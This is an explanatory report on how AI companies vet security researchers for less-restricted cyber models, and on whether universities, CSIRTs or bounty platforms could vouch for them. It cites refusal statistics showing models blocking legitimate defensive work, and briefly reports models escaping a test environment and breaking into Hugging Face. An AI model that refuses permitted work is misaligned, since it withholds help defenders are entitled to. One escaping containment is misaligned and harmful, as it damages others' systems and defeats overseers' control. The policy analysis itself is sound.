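# Intermediary institutions that vouch for security researchers' access to AI

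## How AI companies vet security users today

Trusted access is an arrangement in which an AI company relaxes the cyber safeguards on its models for users it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic both built such programmes during 2026, once their newest models had become so good at breaking into software that neither company wanted to release them to everyone without restrictions. Both companies do the vetting themselves, but an intermediary institution could take on part of the vetting or supervision. Universities, national incident response teams, bug bounty platforms and open-source foundations are the obvious candidates, since they already deal with many researchers AI companies know nothing about.

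### Why models refuse legitimate security work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses the flaw. Defenders write exploits too, because they often can't confirm a suspected flaw without demonstrating it. Many organisations also hire penetration testers, or keep their own "red teams", to attack their systems and find out how far a real intruder would get.

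AI has made all of this much easier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws that the model Claude Mythos Preview found with almost no human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to remotely crash any machine running it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control. A defender wants to find that chain of flaws before an attacker does, and would ask the model for it in much the same words as an attacker would.

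Security people call a capability like this dual-use because it serves both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which might come from a developer about to patch it or from someone looking for a way in. The companies cannot tell which from the wording, so they look at the person making the request.

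For people they have not vetted, the companies train the model to refuse some requests and run classifiers, automated monitors that screen traffic and block what looks dangerous. Both safeguards also block requests from defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's general models "block most cyber work", and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

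OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the effect by counting how often each model complied with difficult security requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. With the classifiers switched off for vetted users, the same model completed 2.0%, so nearly all the refusals came from its training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. One sample prompt requested a tool to bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt the browser's cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. Because OpenAI selected difficult requests, the figures are weak evidence of how often a model refuses routine defensive work, but they show that getting help with requests like these depends heavily on which model a researcher may use.

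Under the established practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, researchers who find a flaw report it privately to those who can fix it and publish only after an agreed time. Anthropic followed a version of this for many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. It held back the details until a fix was ready, but published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew. A national computer security incident response team (CSIRT, or CERT) handles security incidents for a whole country and often coordinates vulnerability reports between the people who find flaws and the firms that must fix them. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in an organisation's systems and follow its published rules. Specialised platforms run bounties for many clients.

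### How restricted access grew during 2026

OpenAI moved first, launching a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Users who passed identity checks faced looser restrictions, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

Anthropic went further and did not release its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to the public. Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April, gave access to eleven launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and one nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days later, lists similar organisations, including Bank of America, Citi,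 Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike, although some of the first grants went to smaller firms that specialise in vulnerability research, such as Trail of Bits and Calif. OpenAI said access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". A self-taught researcher with no employer is much harder to validate than a bank with a large security department, and the early lists contain few signs of such researchers.

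Both programmes then widened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the launch of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security tools and access tiers, to May. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June to the initial 50 or so. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. Later in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI began letting vetted security vendors use its models in the products and services they sell.

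On 12 June the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models it had just released: Mythos 5, which was available to restricted users, and Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, which was available to the public. The government was concerned that users could get around the safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, and that after two weeks of talks the Commerce Secretary allowed Mythos 5 to go back to "certain trusted partners". Hiru News quoted Anthropic's description of those partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. At the administration's request, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The June order applied to foreign nationals regardless of how carefully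 Anthropic had vetted them or what they had done with the model.

From August, the companies replaced invitation-only access with tiers that users could apply to join. OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red on 10 August. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and an earlier, smaller verification scheme into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program and placed Glasswing members in the top tier. By then Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI announced its latest addition, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that it came with further identity and account-security requirements and closer monitoring of risky requests.

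### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes tiers of access that all include the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differ in how much the safeguards allow.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | No default limit; an individual's approval covers that person only | Two days |
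| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

An applicant applies as either an individual or a business, which includes nonprofits, universities and government teams. Individuals provide a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and what they want to use Claude for, and accept the terms.

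Defense Access requires little more. The organisation attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the credentials software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. These are sensible protections against the theft of an approved account, but they do little to vet the applicant. Anthropic establishes who the applicant is and otherwise relies heavily on that person's own description of the work, which is presumably how it can aim to answer in two days.

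Anthropic also requires proof of competence for Red Team Access. The organisation must attest that it runs background checks, uses devices it controls and limits outbound network traffic. An in-house red team must document its employer's security programme, name its leader and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test beforehand. It must also provide professional certifications, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted report of an earlier test.

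Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are legally allowed to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank payment networks, and explain what the tier below prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The guide does not specify what officials look at or whether they can veto an applicant. A European grid operator's red team would presumably have to satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic.

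Approved members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless they are organisations that already have an exemption. By default, a human reviews what the automated monitors flag. Anthropic may limit or end a member's access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

Part of Anthropic's process already resembles delegated vetting. Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, the organisation's own administrator decides which employees get access, without a new application for each. In the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. The employer therefore vouches for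 its staff, supervises them, and can lose access if it is careless. A company cannot bring in external testers under its own approval; the testing firm has to apply for itself. With separate permission, a firm may provide operated access, meaning that it runs Claude on its clients' behalf and gives them only the finished work.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI offers security users two levels of access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis and patch validation. Daybreak Red gives access to the specialised cyber models for penetration testing and exploit development, though GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says that a few have Red as exceptions.

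An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. Reviewers could easily disagree about the last criterion. The company says a commercial contract alone is not enough to gain access.

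According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the programme had reached 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by 3 September. That figure combines Blue and Red, so it does not show how many can use the models that will write an exploit on request. In OpenAI's own August test, those models scored 95% and the others 2%.

Both companies' programmes limit independent researchers, but in different ways. OpenAI's current model list shows that Blue approval alone leaves the standard safeguards in force on GPT-6 Astra and all models in the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 series. Reduced refusals on the newest models require Red approval, which independent researchers cannot apply for. Anthropic does give individuals its latest Mythos models, but only in its lowest tier, where they may validate vulnerabilities but not develop exploits or offensive tools. A bug bounty hunter's ordinary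 work includes both, because showing that a flaw is serious often means building the attack.

### Outside credentials as evidence

Anthropic relies partly on other institutions to vet applicants for Red Team Access. A penetration testing firm can support its application with any one of several forms of evidence in its own name. One is full membership of FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association that vets the teams it admits. Another is a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that can assign identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The firm can also use a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw, or accreditation from a body such as CREST, which assesses testing firms. A smaller firm with none of these must instead have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its testing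 services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference.

Bug bounties play a minor part in the scheme. A company that has run a paid bounty for at least 12 months can cite it as evidence of a serious security programme. Bounty hunters' public profiles, which record their findings, are mentioned only in a reminder to applicants to check that their links work.

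In all these cases, Anthropic uses the results of some vetting that an outside institution did for its own purposes. FIRST admits teams so that they can share information about incidents with people they trust, and CREST assesses testers so that clients can hire them with some confidence. Neither set out to decide who should have an AI model that writes exploits. They also take on no duty to Anthropic by appearing on the list, so if an accredited firm uses its access to commit crimes, nothing in the programme obliges the accrediting body to notice, report it or bear any of the loss.

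The credentials therefore work as attestation, in which an intermediary states that a fact about somebody is true. Under sponsorship, the intermediary would also have a continuing duty to supervise the researcher and would face consequences if the researcher misused access. The credentials also favour people who belong to a firm. A lone researcher with dozens of CVE credits cannot apply for anything above Defense Access, while a company can use one recent credit in its name to support an application for 75 seats.

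OpenAI is less specific about credentials. It tells applicants that it may ask for "verification or trust information" but does not list what counts. It has started one pilot with an organisation that might some day act as an intermediary, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supplies threat intelligence and incident support to thousands of American public bodies, from water utilities to schools. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders training and access to Daybreak. OpenAI describes the centre's role as training and supporting these defenders, and does not mention it vouching for anyone.

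### The argument over who chooses

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* made the main criticism. It argued that an edge in cybersecurity, which for decades came from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models, and that two companies control that access. Organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Selective access also benefits the companies commercially, since they can sell a dangerous capability while keeping it out of general release. Axios left open whether the favoured users would pull ahead of everyone else. The tiers introduced later in the year partly address this criticism, because security teams can now apply through a public form with published criteria, but the company still decides who gets access.

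That company may also be a competitor, since Anthropic and OpenAI both sell products that scan code for flaws, as do some of the firms that apply to them. A dispute in the autumn showed that some users have little trust in the arrangement. Johnson reported that OpenAI had told members it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that they would be training their own replacement. OpenAI's safety lead answered that users could still opt out of model training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

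Governments draw the same criticism when they decide who gets access. After the June order, DW noted that the Trump administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations for Mythos 5. Hiru News quoted a critic who complained that nobody knew how the companies were chosen or why everyone else was denied access.

The companies' case for keeping control begins with the risk. OpenAI accepts that a model with reduced safeguards is more dangerous, because a user may misuse it or the model itself may misbehave. It responds with identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations, most of which only the model's operator can carry out. OpenAI and Anthropic see the traffic and can cut off an account at once, while a university or bounty platform would see only what the company chose to share. As an example of a model misbehaving, over the summer OpenAI's models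 escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Even careful vetting of users gives no protection against such an accident, and a sponsor would have to ask whether it was vouching for the researcher alone or for the model as well.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct use of a model is the riskiest form of access because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas a customer who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to cause harm. The company would rather restrict access to the model and share its results widely. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with 16 large security providers, including IBM, Accenture and KPMG, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* listed in August.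 OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* specifies that the approved partner keeps the access and does not transfer it to the customer. This arrangement helps a hospital that wants its software fixed, but it is much less useful to a researcher who needs to ask the model questions that no product designer anticipated.

These arguments strongly support the company keeping the logs and the ability to shut off access. They give less support to the company alone deciding who counts as a genuine researcher, since someone else could make that judgement while the company kept monitoring. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might, in the medium term, be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing, but it did not say whether such a body would vet users.

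### Three questions for any intermediary

Whether an existing institution could take on that judgement depends first on its capacity. It needs staff who can tell a capable, honest researcher from a convincing impostor and keep monitoring researchers after approving them. Anthropic is behind on its own two-week target for red teams, and a volunteer-run foundation would start with far less money.

An institution's incentives could also distort its vetting. It might earn a fee for each person it approves, want the prestige of having many approved members, or depend on a government that would like to see the vulnerabilities before anyone else does. An institution that loses nothing when it vouches for the wrong person has little reason to resist these pressures.

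An intermediary's endorsement may not be accepted in other countries. A university in Brazil or a national CSIRT in Kenya may know its researchers well, but it would have to persuade a company in California and, for the top tier of access, officials in Washington. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users whom Anthropic itself had vetted.

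## Proposals to let other institutions vouch for researchers

Before the access programmes of 2026, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy report written mainly for AI developers, raised the option of letting an outside body decide who counts as a genuine researcher. Several proposals from 2026 would have the companies share that decision, or at least the writing of the rules. All of these documents go into more detail about who deserves access than about who should vouch for researchers. None recommends that a university, a national CSIRT, a bounty platform or an open-source foundation sponsor researchers and answer for their conduct. The case for giving those institutions this role rests on analogy with work they already do.

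### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* criticizes AI companies for tending to restrict dangerous capabilities based on what a criminal could do with them, without working out which defenders could use them safely. A blanket restriction may hurt defenders more than attackers, who can steal a model, build their own or use an open one slightly behind the best. The report recommends "differential access", which means arranging access so that defenders gain an advantage, and describes three approaches.

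Under "promote access", which suits models that pose little risk, the developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to adopt it through early access, grants and discounts. "Manage access" sorts users into tiers. In the report's example, makers of operating systems and large security vendors get a model with minimal safeguards. Startups, smaller vendors and security researchers can use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, but not to plan a detailed attack on a chosen target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. "Deny by default" restricts the most dangerous models to a few defenders or, in its extreme form, to the developer and governments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current tiers are closest to "manage access".

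A developer chooses among these mainly by the model's skill, which the report uses as a stand-in for risk because risk is hard to estimate. The report borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's rating is its highest score in any area of cyber work, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5.

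The report then ranks defenders by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on an organisation, either because other people's security relies on it or because it keeps an essential service running. Maturity combines the organisation's own security with its ability to use AI tools. "Keystone defenders" such as Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are both critical and mature. Many energy companies are critical but immature, and the report puts them in the top priority group too, though often through the security vendors that serve them.

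Independent hackers who look for flaws to get them fixed, bug bounty participants and academic researchers belong to a third group, "force multipliers", who are mature but not critical. The report puts them second in priority. It also expects them to be among the first to lose access if a model's capability or the risk of misuse rose sharply, because they are numerous and scattered, which makes them hard to oversee. A sponsor could help by overseeing a few hundred people whom the AI company has never met. The report instead suggests secure sandboxes or virtual laboratories where vetted individuals with strong track records could use the tools.

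Outside institutions provide evidence for the ranking. To judge whether an applicant is trustworthy, a developer might look at past incidents, independent audits, security certificates and references from peers. Membership of a CERT network or an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which organisations in one sector exchange warnings, is a sign of cooperation and responsible handling of intelligence. Most of this evidence suits organisations. A lone researcher has no annual audit to show, so the developer would have to rely heavily on peer references, and the report does not specify who the referees would be or what would happen to one who recommended a criminal.

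### Scheme B and the role of outside bodies

*Asymmetry by Design* gives four sample schemes, of which Scheme B, "Dual-Use Authorization for Security Researchers", deals directly with independent researchers. Filters on the model's inputs and outputs would block most users' dual-use requests, such as one for a proof-of-concept exploit, but authorised researchers would get an answer. When they signed up, these researchers would go through a know-your-customer process, an identity check like the ones banks make, and they would authenticate themselves again whenever they used the advanced features. They might also have to accept multi-factor authentication and more detailed logging, so that the developer could detect misuse, including by someone using a stolen account.

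The scheme is meant for large numbers of people, including academics and, in the report's example, hackers authorised "via a bug bounty program". According to the report, the community could include tens of thousands of skilled people. The bounty platform HackerOne had over a million registered users, but the report assumes most are inactive or hobbyists.

A developer would need classifiers that recognise dual-use requests and resist attempts to trick them, and a system to identify researchers and monitor what they do. It might also hesitate for fear of being sued. The report therefore suggests that governments grant safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, to developers that offer an agreed range of capabilities with suitable safeguards, and to researchers who use those capabilities for security research. This would remove one obstacle to wider access, but it would also weaken a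 developer's reason to vet carefully unless the protection had strict conditions and somebody checked that they were met.

Scheme B comes closest to naming an intermediary with its bounty programme, but it doesn't specify whether the platform would check identities, certify a researcher's record or just supply a list of names. The report's general account of how applications should work goes further, letting either the developer or a third party that manages the process run background checks and decide who gets access. Its example of a third party is "an independent body accrediting individuals as qualified cyber experts". Such a body might know the field better than the developer, and it could avoid the conflict of interest when an applicant is the developer's competitor.

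The report would therefore let a developer hand the entire admission decision to an outside body, but only as an option in some arrangements. Monitoring stays with the developer. Because the outside body has no stated duty to supervise the people it admits and faces no stated penalty for admitting the wrong ones, its role is closer to attestation with decision-making power than to sponsorship.

### The proposals of 2026

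By June 2026, Anthropic was predicting that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Three months later, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. The best practical argument for delegation is that nobody can close a gap of that size by reading applications one at a time at the present pace.

The independent body that Anthropic suggested in April may not be meant to vet researchers. The company raised the idea just after promising joint recommendations on disclosure, patching and standards for regulated industries, and it did not list vetting researchers among the topics.

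Four employees of the American cable company Comcast made a fuller case for having someone other than AI companies decide which researchers get access, in an essay for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. They propose a practice called Responsible Advanced Access, modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Before disclosure had rules, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, vendors sometimes denied them, and users suffered. The CERT Coordination Center, founded at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, and the teams that followed it helped turn disclosure into a predictable process with written standards.

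The essay calls for public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order access widens, who convenes the process, and who defines the rules and the penalties for breaking them. Eligibility would depend mainly on how much harm disrupting an organisation would cause. Comcast would easily qualify, but a researcher working alone would struggle to unless the essay's other criterion, technology "uniquely positioned to surface meaningful findings", were interpreted to include individuals. The suggested conveners are existing American forums that don't know individual researchers, such as a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, the councils that coordinate critical sectors, and groups led by the standards agency NIST.

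The analogy with disclosure is a good argument for publishing the criteria. It is a weaker argument for vouching, because a disclosure coordinator can test whether a reported flaw is real, while a sponsor has to predict how a person will behave.

*Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, from the software industry's trade association, BSA, recommends that governments and companies together design a voluntary, phased rollout, starting with the most capable and influential defenders. The rollout would have defined roles and criteria and be aligned across countries. The paper cites as precedents the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the partnership between the American and British government institutes that test models. It does not specify which body would check the defenders.

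*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, is more concerned with the state's role. It discusses who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It mainly contrasts the European Union with the United States. In the EU, a published law gives the AI Office power to evaluate models. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 established a voluntary government preview of new models, with a classified threshold for which models it covers. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the US government alone and is easier to pressure. It also expects countries that can lose access overnight to turn to open models, many of them Chinese.

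An intermediary outside the United States would meet the same difficulty. A university can vouch for a researcher's honesty and competence, but not for what the researcher's government might demand. In an October version of its guide, Anthropic listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including its legal and regulatory environment and the risk that the capability is diverted or that the organisation is compelled to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. *Asymmetry by Design* similarly counts ties to adversarial countries against an applicant.

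The most detailed division of duties is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which deals with outside evaluators rather than security researchers. These evaluators test the AI models themselves, sometimes with access to the models' inner workings. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. It proposes that the developer provide most of the technical controls, such as secure environments and credentials that expire automatically. The developer and evaluator would share responsibility for screening staff, reviewing session logs, reporting breaches and closing accounts when the work ends.

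This is close to what a sponsor would have to do, and it shows how much routine administration the job involves. But Hurel and colleagues suggest waiving liability for research done in good faith, while a sponsor by definition bears a financial cost when its researcher misuses access. They also found no shared international standard for giving third parties access to frontier models, so a sponsor would have none to adopt.

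### Attestation, sponsorship and operated access

The proposals are vague about what an intermediary would be responsible for. It could attest to a fact about a researcher, sponsor the researcher, or operate the model itself, and the choice determines who can detect misuse and who has a reason to prevent it.

| | Attestation | Sponsorship | Operated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts | The AI company | The AI company, and the sponsor if the agreement gives it the logs | The intermediary, which writes them, and the AI company if it retains the data |
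| Who can revoke | The AI company; the intermediary can only withdraw its statement | The sponsor can drop a researcher; the AI company can drop the researcher or the sponsor | The AI company can cut off the intermediary; the intermediary can stop serving a client |
| Who pays for misuse | The intermediary loses at most some reputation | The sponsor bears an agreed part of the cost | Depends on the contract between the company and the intermediary |

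Attestation is the easiest to provide, but it can go out of date, and the AI company has to handle whatever happens after it is given. For example, if an accrediting body later expels a testing firm, the firm keeps its access until the AI company notices.

Under sponsorship, someone close to the researcher shares the job of supervision, but it is hard to decide how much the sponsor should see. A sponsor without the logs of the researcher's AI use depends on the AI company to report trouble, and can supervise only as any employer does, by knowing what the person is working on. A sponsor with the logs could read about unfixed flaws, which would make it a target for spies and might tempt it to use what it learned. The closest existing model is Anthropic's programme, in which an employer's administrator chooses which staff get access. An employer can already discipline its staff, while a bounty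 platform or foundation has much less power over volunteers and freelancers.

Operated access already exists on a commercial scale. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the current version of its partner programme for security firms, lets partners either embed the model in a product with limited functions or provide a managed service in which their trained staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the result. The bounty platform HackerOne is a partner and therefore already an operator, but it uses the models to help teams find and fix flaws, not to give its hackers direct access.

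Anthropic's rules are more explicit. In a managed service, the firm's staff review everything before delivery, and the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The firm needs separate approval for each service, must name a company officer who signs off, and can lose its place in the programme for serving customers without approval. Anthropic also accepts applications for "constrained" defensive products, which customers can use without directing the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, but only for internal use, so Anthropic can still check what a firm asks the model on a customer's behalf.

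Neither company's public description covers who would compensate the victim if an operator, or one of its employees, used the model for an attack. Anthropic's partners sign an addendum that may cover this. The chain of responsibility is short, though, because the operator typed the prompt and the AI company knows which operator it was.

The same feature limits how useful operated access is to researchers. Finding a subtle flaw takes many rounds of questions, each depending on the last answer. A researcher who must pass every question through someone else's staff will work slowly and reveal the idea to them. *Asymmetry by Design* points out related problems with its Scheme D, in which a government or developer keeps a very powerful model to itself and uses it to test other people's defences. The operator may need access to sensitive systems. If an intelligence agency is involved, clients may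 fear that it will keep the flaws it finds as weapons. A private operator may charge more than the neediest clients can pay.

### An invented example: one careless sponsor

Sponsorship is thus the form most likely to give independent researchers direct access to a capable model while making someone other than the AI company answerable for them. It depends on sponsors judging people better than the company can. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows what happens when most sponsors do and one does not.

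Suppose an AI company itself vets 10,000 applicants for access, 20 of whom are malicious. If it misses 20% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 15% of the 9,980 honest ones, it admits 4 attackers and turns away 1,497 legitimate researchers.

Now suppose that 100 sponsors vet 100 applicants each. Because they know their own communities, they wrongly accept only 5% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject only 5% of the honest ones. On average, 1 attacker gets in and 499 honest researchers are turned away, both fewer than without delegation.

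Then one sponsor becomes careless and approves everyone. Attackers choose where to apply, so once they learn which sponsor is careless, all 20 apply there and get in, five times as many as under direct vetting. The average miss rate across all 100 sponsors rises only from 5% to 5.95%, and if the attackers were spread evenly, the expected number admitted would rise only from 1 to about 1.2. The number of honest researchers turned away falls slightly, to 495, so anyone judging the system by complaints would think it had improved.

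The expected number of attackers admitted is 20 times the average miss rate if applicants cannot choose their sponsor, but 20 times the highest miss rate if they can. One careless sponsor therefore determines the second figure, even if the other 99 are excellent. The web had the same problem with careless certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites. In this example, when applicants can choose, delegation admits more attackers than direct vetting if any sponsor misses more than 20% of them.

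Even careful sponsors can let an attacker through if they don't share their refusals, because the attacker can apply to one after another. With a 5% chance at each sponsor, an attacker has a 23% chance of getting past at least one of five, which is higher than with a single application to the company. This calculation assumes the sponsors' mistakes are independent. In practice, a well-made false identity might fool most sponsors and a clumsy one might fool none, so an attacker would probably benefit less from repeated attempts. A shared record of refusals would reduce that benefit further, though it would also spread one sponsor's unfair decision to all the others.

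Assigning applicants to sponsors at random would bring the expected number of attackers back to about 1.2. It would also remove the reason for having sponsors, who were supposed to vet applicants better because they knew them.

Quotas limit the damage only if they are very small. A cap of 100 researchers per sponsor makes no difference, because the careless sponsor still has room for all 20 attackers. With a cap of 10, it could admit 10 of them, and the other 10 would each have a 5% chance of getting in elsewhere, for an expected total of about 10.5. Direct vetting admits 4 attackers. To match that, the cap would have to be 3, which lets in an expected total of at most 3.9. But 100 sponsors with 3 places each can admit only 300 people, leaving out about 9,700 honest applicants. Recruiting thousands more sponsors would restore the places but make it more likely that one of them is careless.

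Liability would give sponsors a financial reason to check applicants carefully. If each sponsor had to pay $100,000 for every attacker it approved, a careful sponsor with an average share of the attackers would expect to pay $1,000, which a university could budget for. The careless sponsor would owe $2 million if investigators traced all 20 cases back to it. If that threat made it check properly and cut its miss rate to 10%, the attackers would still choose it, but it would approve only 2 of them.

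The penalty could also frighten other sponsors into rejecting honest applicants. If every sponsor rejected 15% of them to be safe, the total would return to 1,497, the same as under direct vetting. A small foundation would also go bankrupt long before it had paid $2 million, and a criminal who set up a sponsor to admit attackers would not mind losing it.

If 100 sponsors pooled their liability and split the $2 million equally, each would pay $20,000. More sponsors could survive that, and the careful ones would have good reason to watch the careless one. But the careless sponsor would pay only 1% of the damage it caused.

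An auditor could look for the weak sponsor directly by sending each sponsor three fake applicants who resemble attackers and suspending any sponsor that approved two or more. The sponsor that approves everyone would always fail. A careful sponsor that misses 5% of attackers would fail less than 1% of the time, so on average the test would wrongly suspend fewer than one of the 99 careful sponsors. The test is much less reliable at catching moderately careless sponsors. A sponsor that misses half of attackers would pass half the time, and if all 20 attackers applied through it, about 10 would get in.

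If the audit removes the careless sponsor before the attackers find it, they must try the careful ones, and the expected number of attackers admitted drops back to 1. If the audit comes later, the AI company has to decide what to do with the 100 people the sponsor approved. Cutting them all off would stop the 20 attackers but also take access away from 80 honest researchers. Having careful sponsors recheck them would leave 1 attacker with access and wrongly reject 4 honest researchers, but all 20 attackers would have had access until the company ordered the recheck.

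## Universities: the Linux "hypocrite commits" study and campus approval of AI tools

Universities have more power over researchers than most other institutions that might sponsor them. They can discipline the staff they employ and the students they supervise, and many have a board that reviews the ethics of planned research. Even so, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota experimented on the developers of the Linux kernel in 2020 without telling them. The developers eventually responded by refusing contributions from the entire university.

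### The experiment on Linux developers

People propose changes to the Linux kernel by emailing them, as patches, to the developers who maintain that part of the code. A patch the maintainers accept becomes a commit, an entry in the kernel's permanent history. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to find out whether a malicious contributor could get a vulnerability past the maintainers' review.

Wu and Lu (2020) describe their method in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They collected 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, and studied why reviewers had missed the bugs. They also looked for "immature vulnerabilities", places in the kernel where a vulnerability lacked one condition, such as the program still using memory it has released. A patch of a few lines could supply that condition while fixing a minor bug, and a reviewer who checked only the fix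 might well approve it. Wu and Lu called such a patch a "hypocrite commit".

For the live test, the researchers chose three immature vulnerabilities, found a minor bug related to each, and wrote a flawed fix and a correct one for each bug. Their procedure was to email the flawed fix, wait for a maintainer to reply that it looked good, then immediately point out the new bug and send the correct version. They used Gmail accounts under false names. They later explained that they could not ask the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021).

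The researchers sent five such emails between 4 and 21 August 2020, according to a timeline that Cook (2021), a member of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, discussed on the kernel mailing list. The news site LWN later worked out what was in them, and Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reproduces its account. One email was an ordinary bug fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. In another, the planted bug didn't work, so the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs, and the maintainers rejected all three, though not always because they had spotted the bug.

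No planted vulnerability reached anyone's computer. But the experiment proved less than the researchers had hoped, because a maintainer who rejects a flawed patch for a reason unrelated to the flaw has neither caught the attack nor fallen for it.

### What the ethics board decided

American universities review research on people through an institutional review board, or IRB. Wu and Lu did not consult theirs before sending the patches because they believed they were studying a process, not the people who carried it out. They submitted the paper to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading academic computer security conferences, where four reviewers rated it among the top 5% of submissions.

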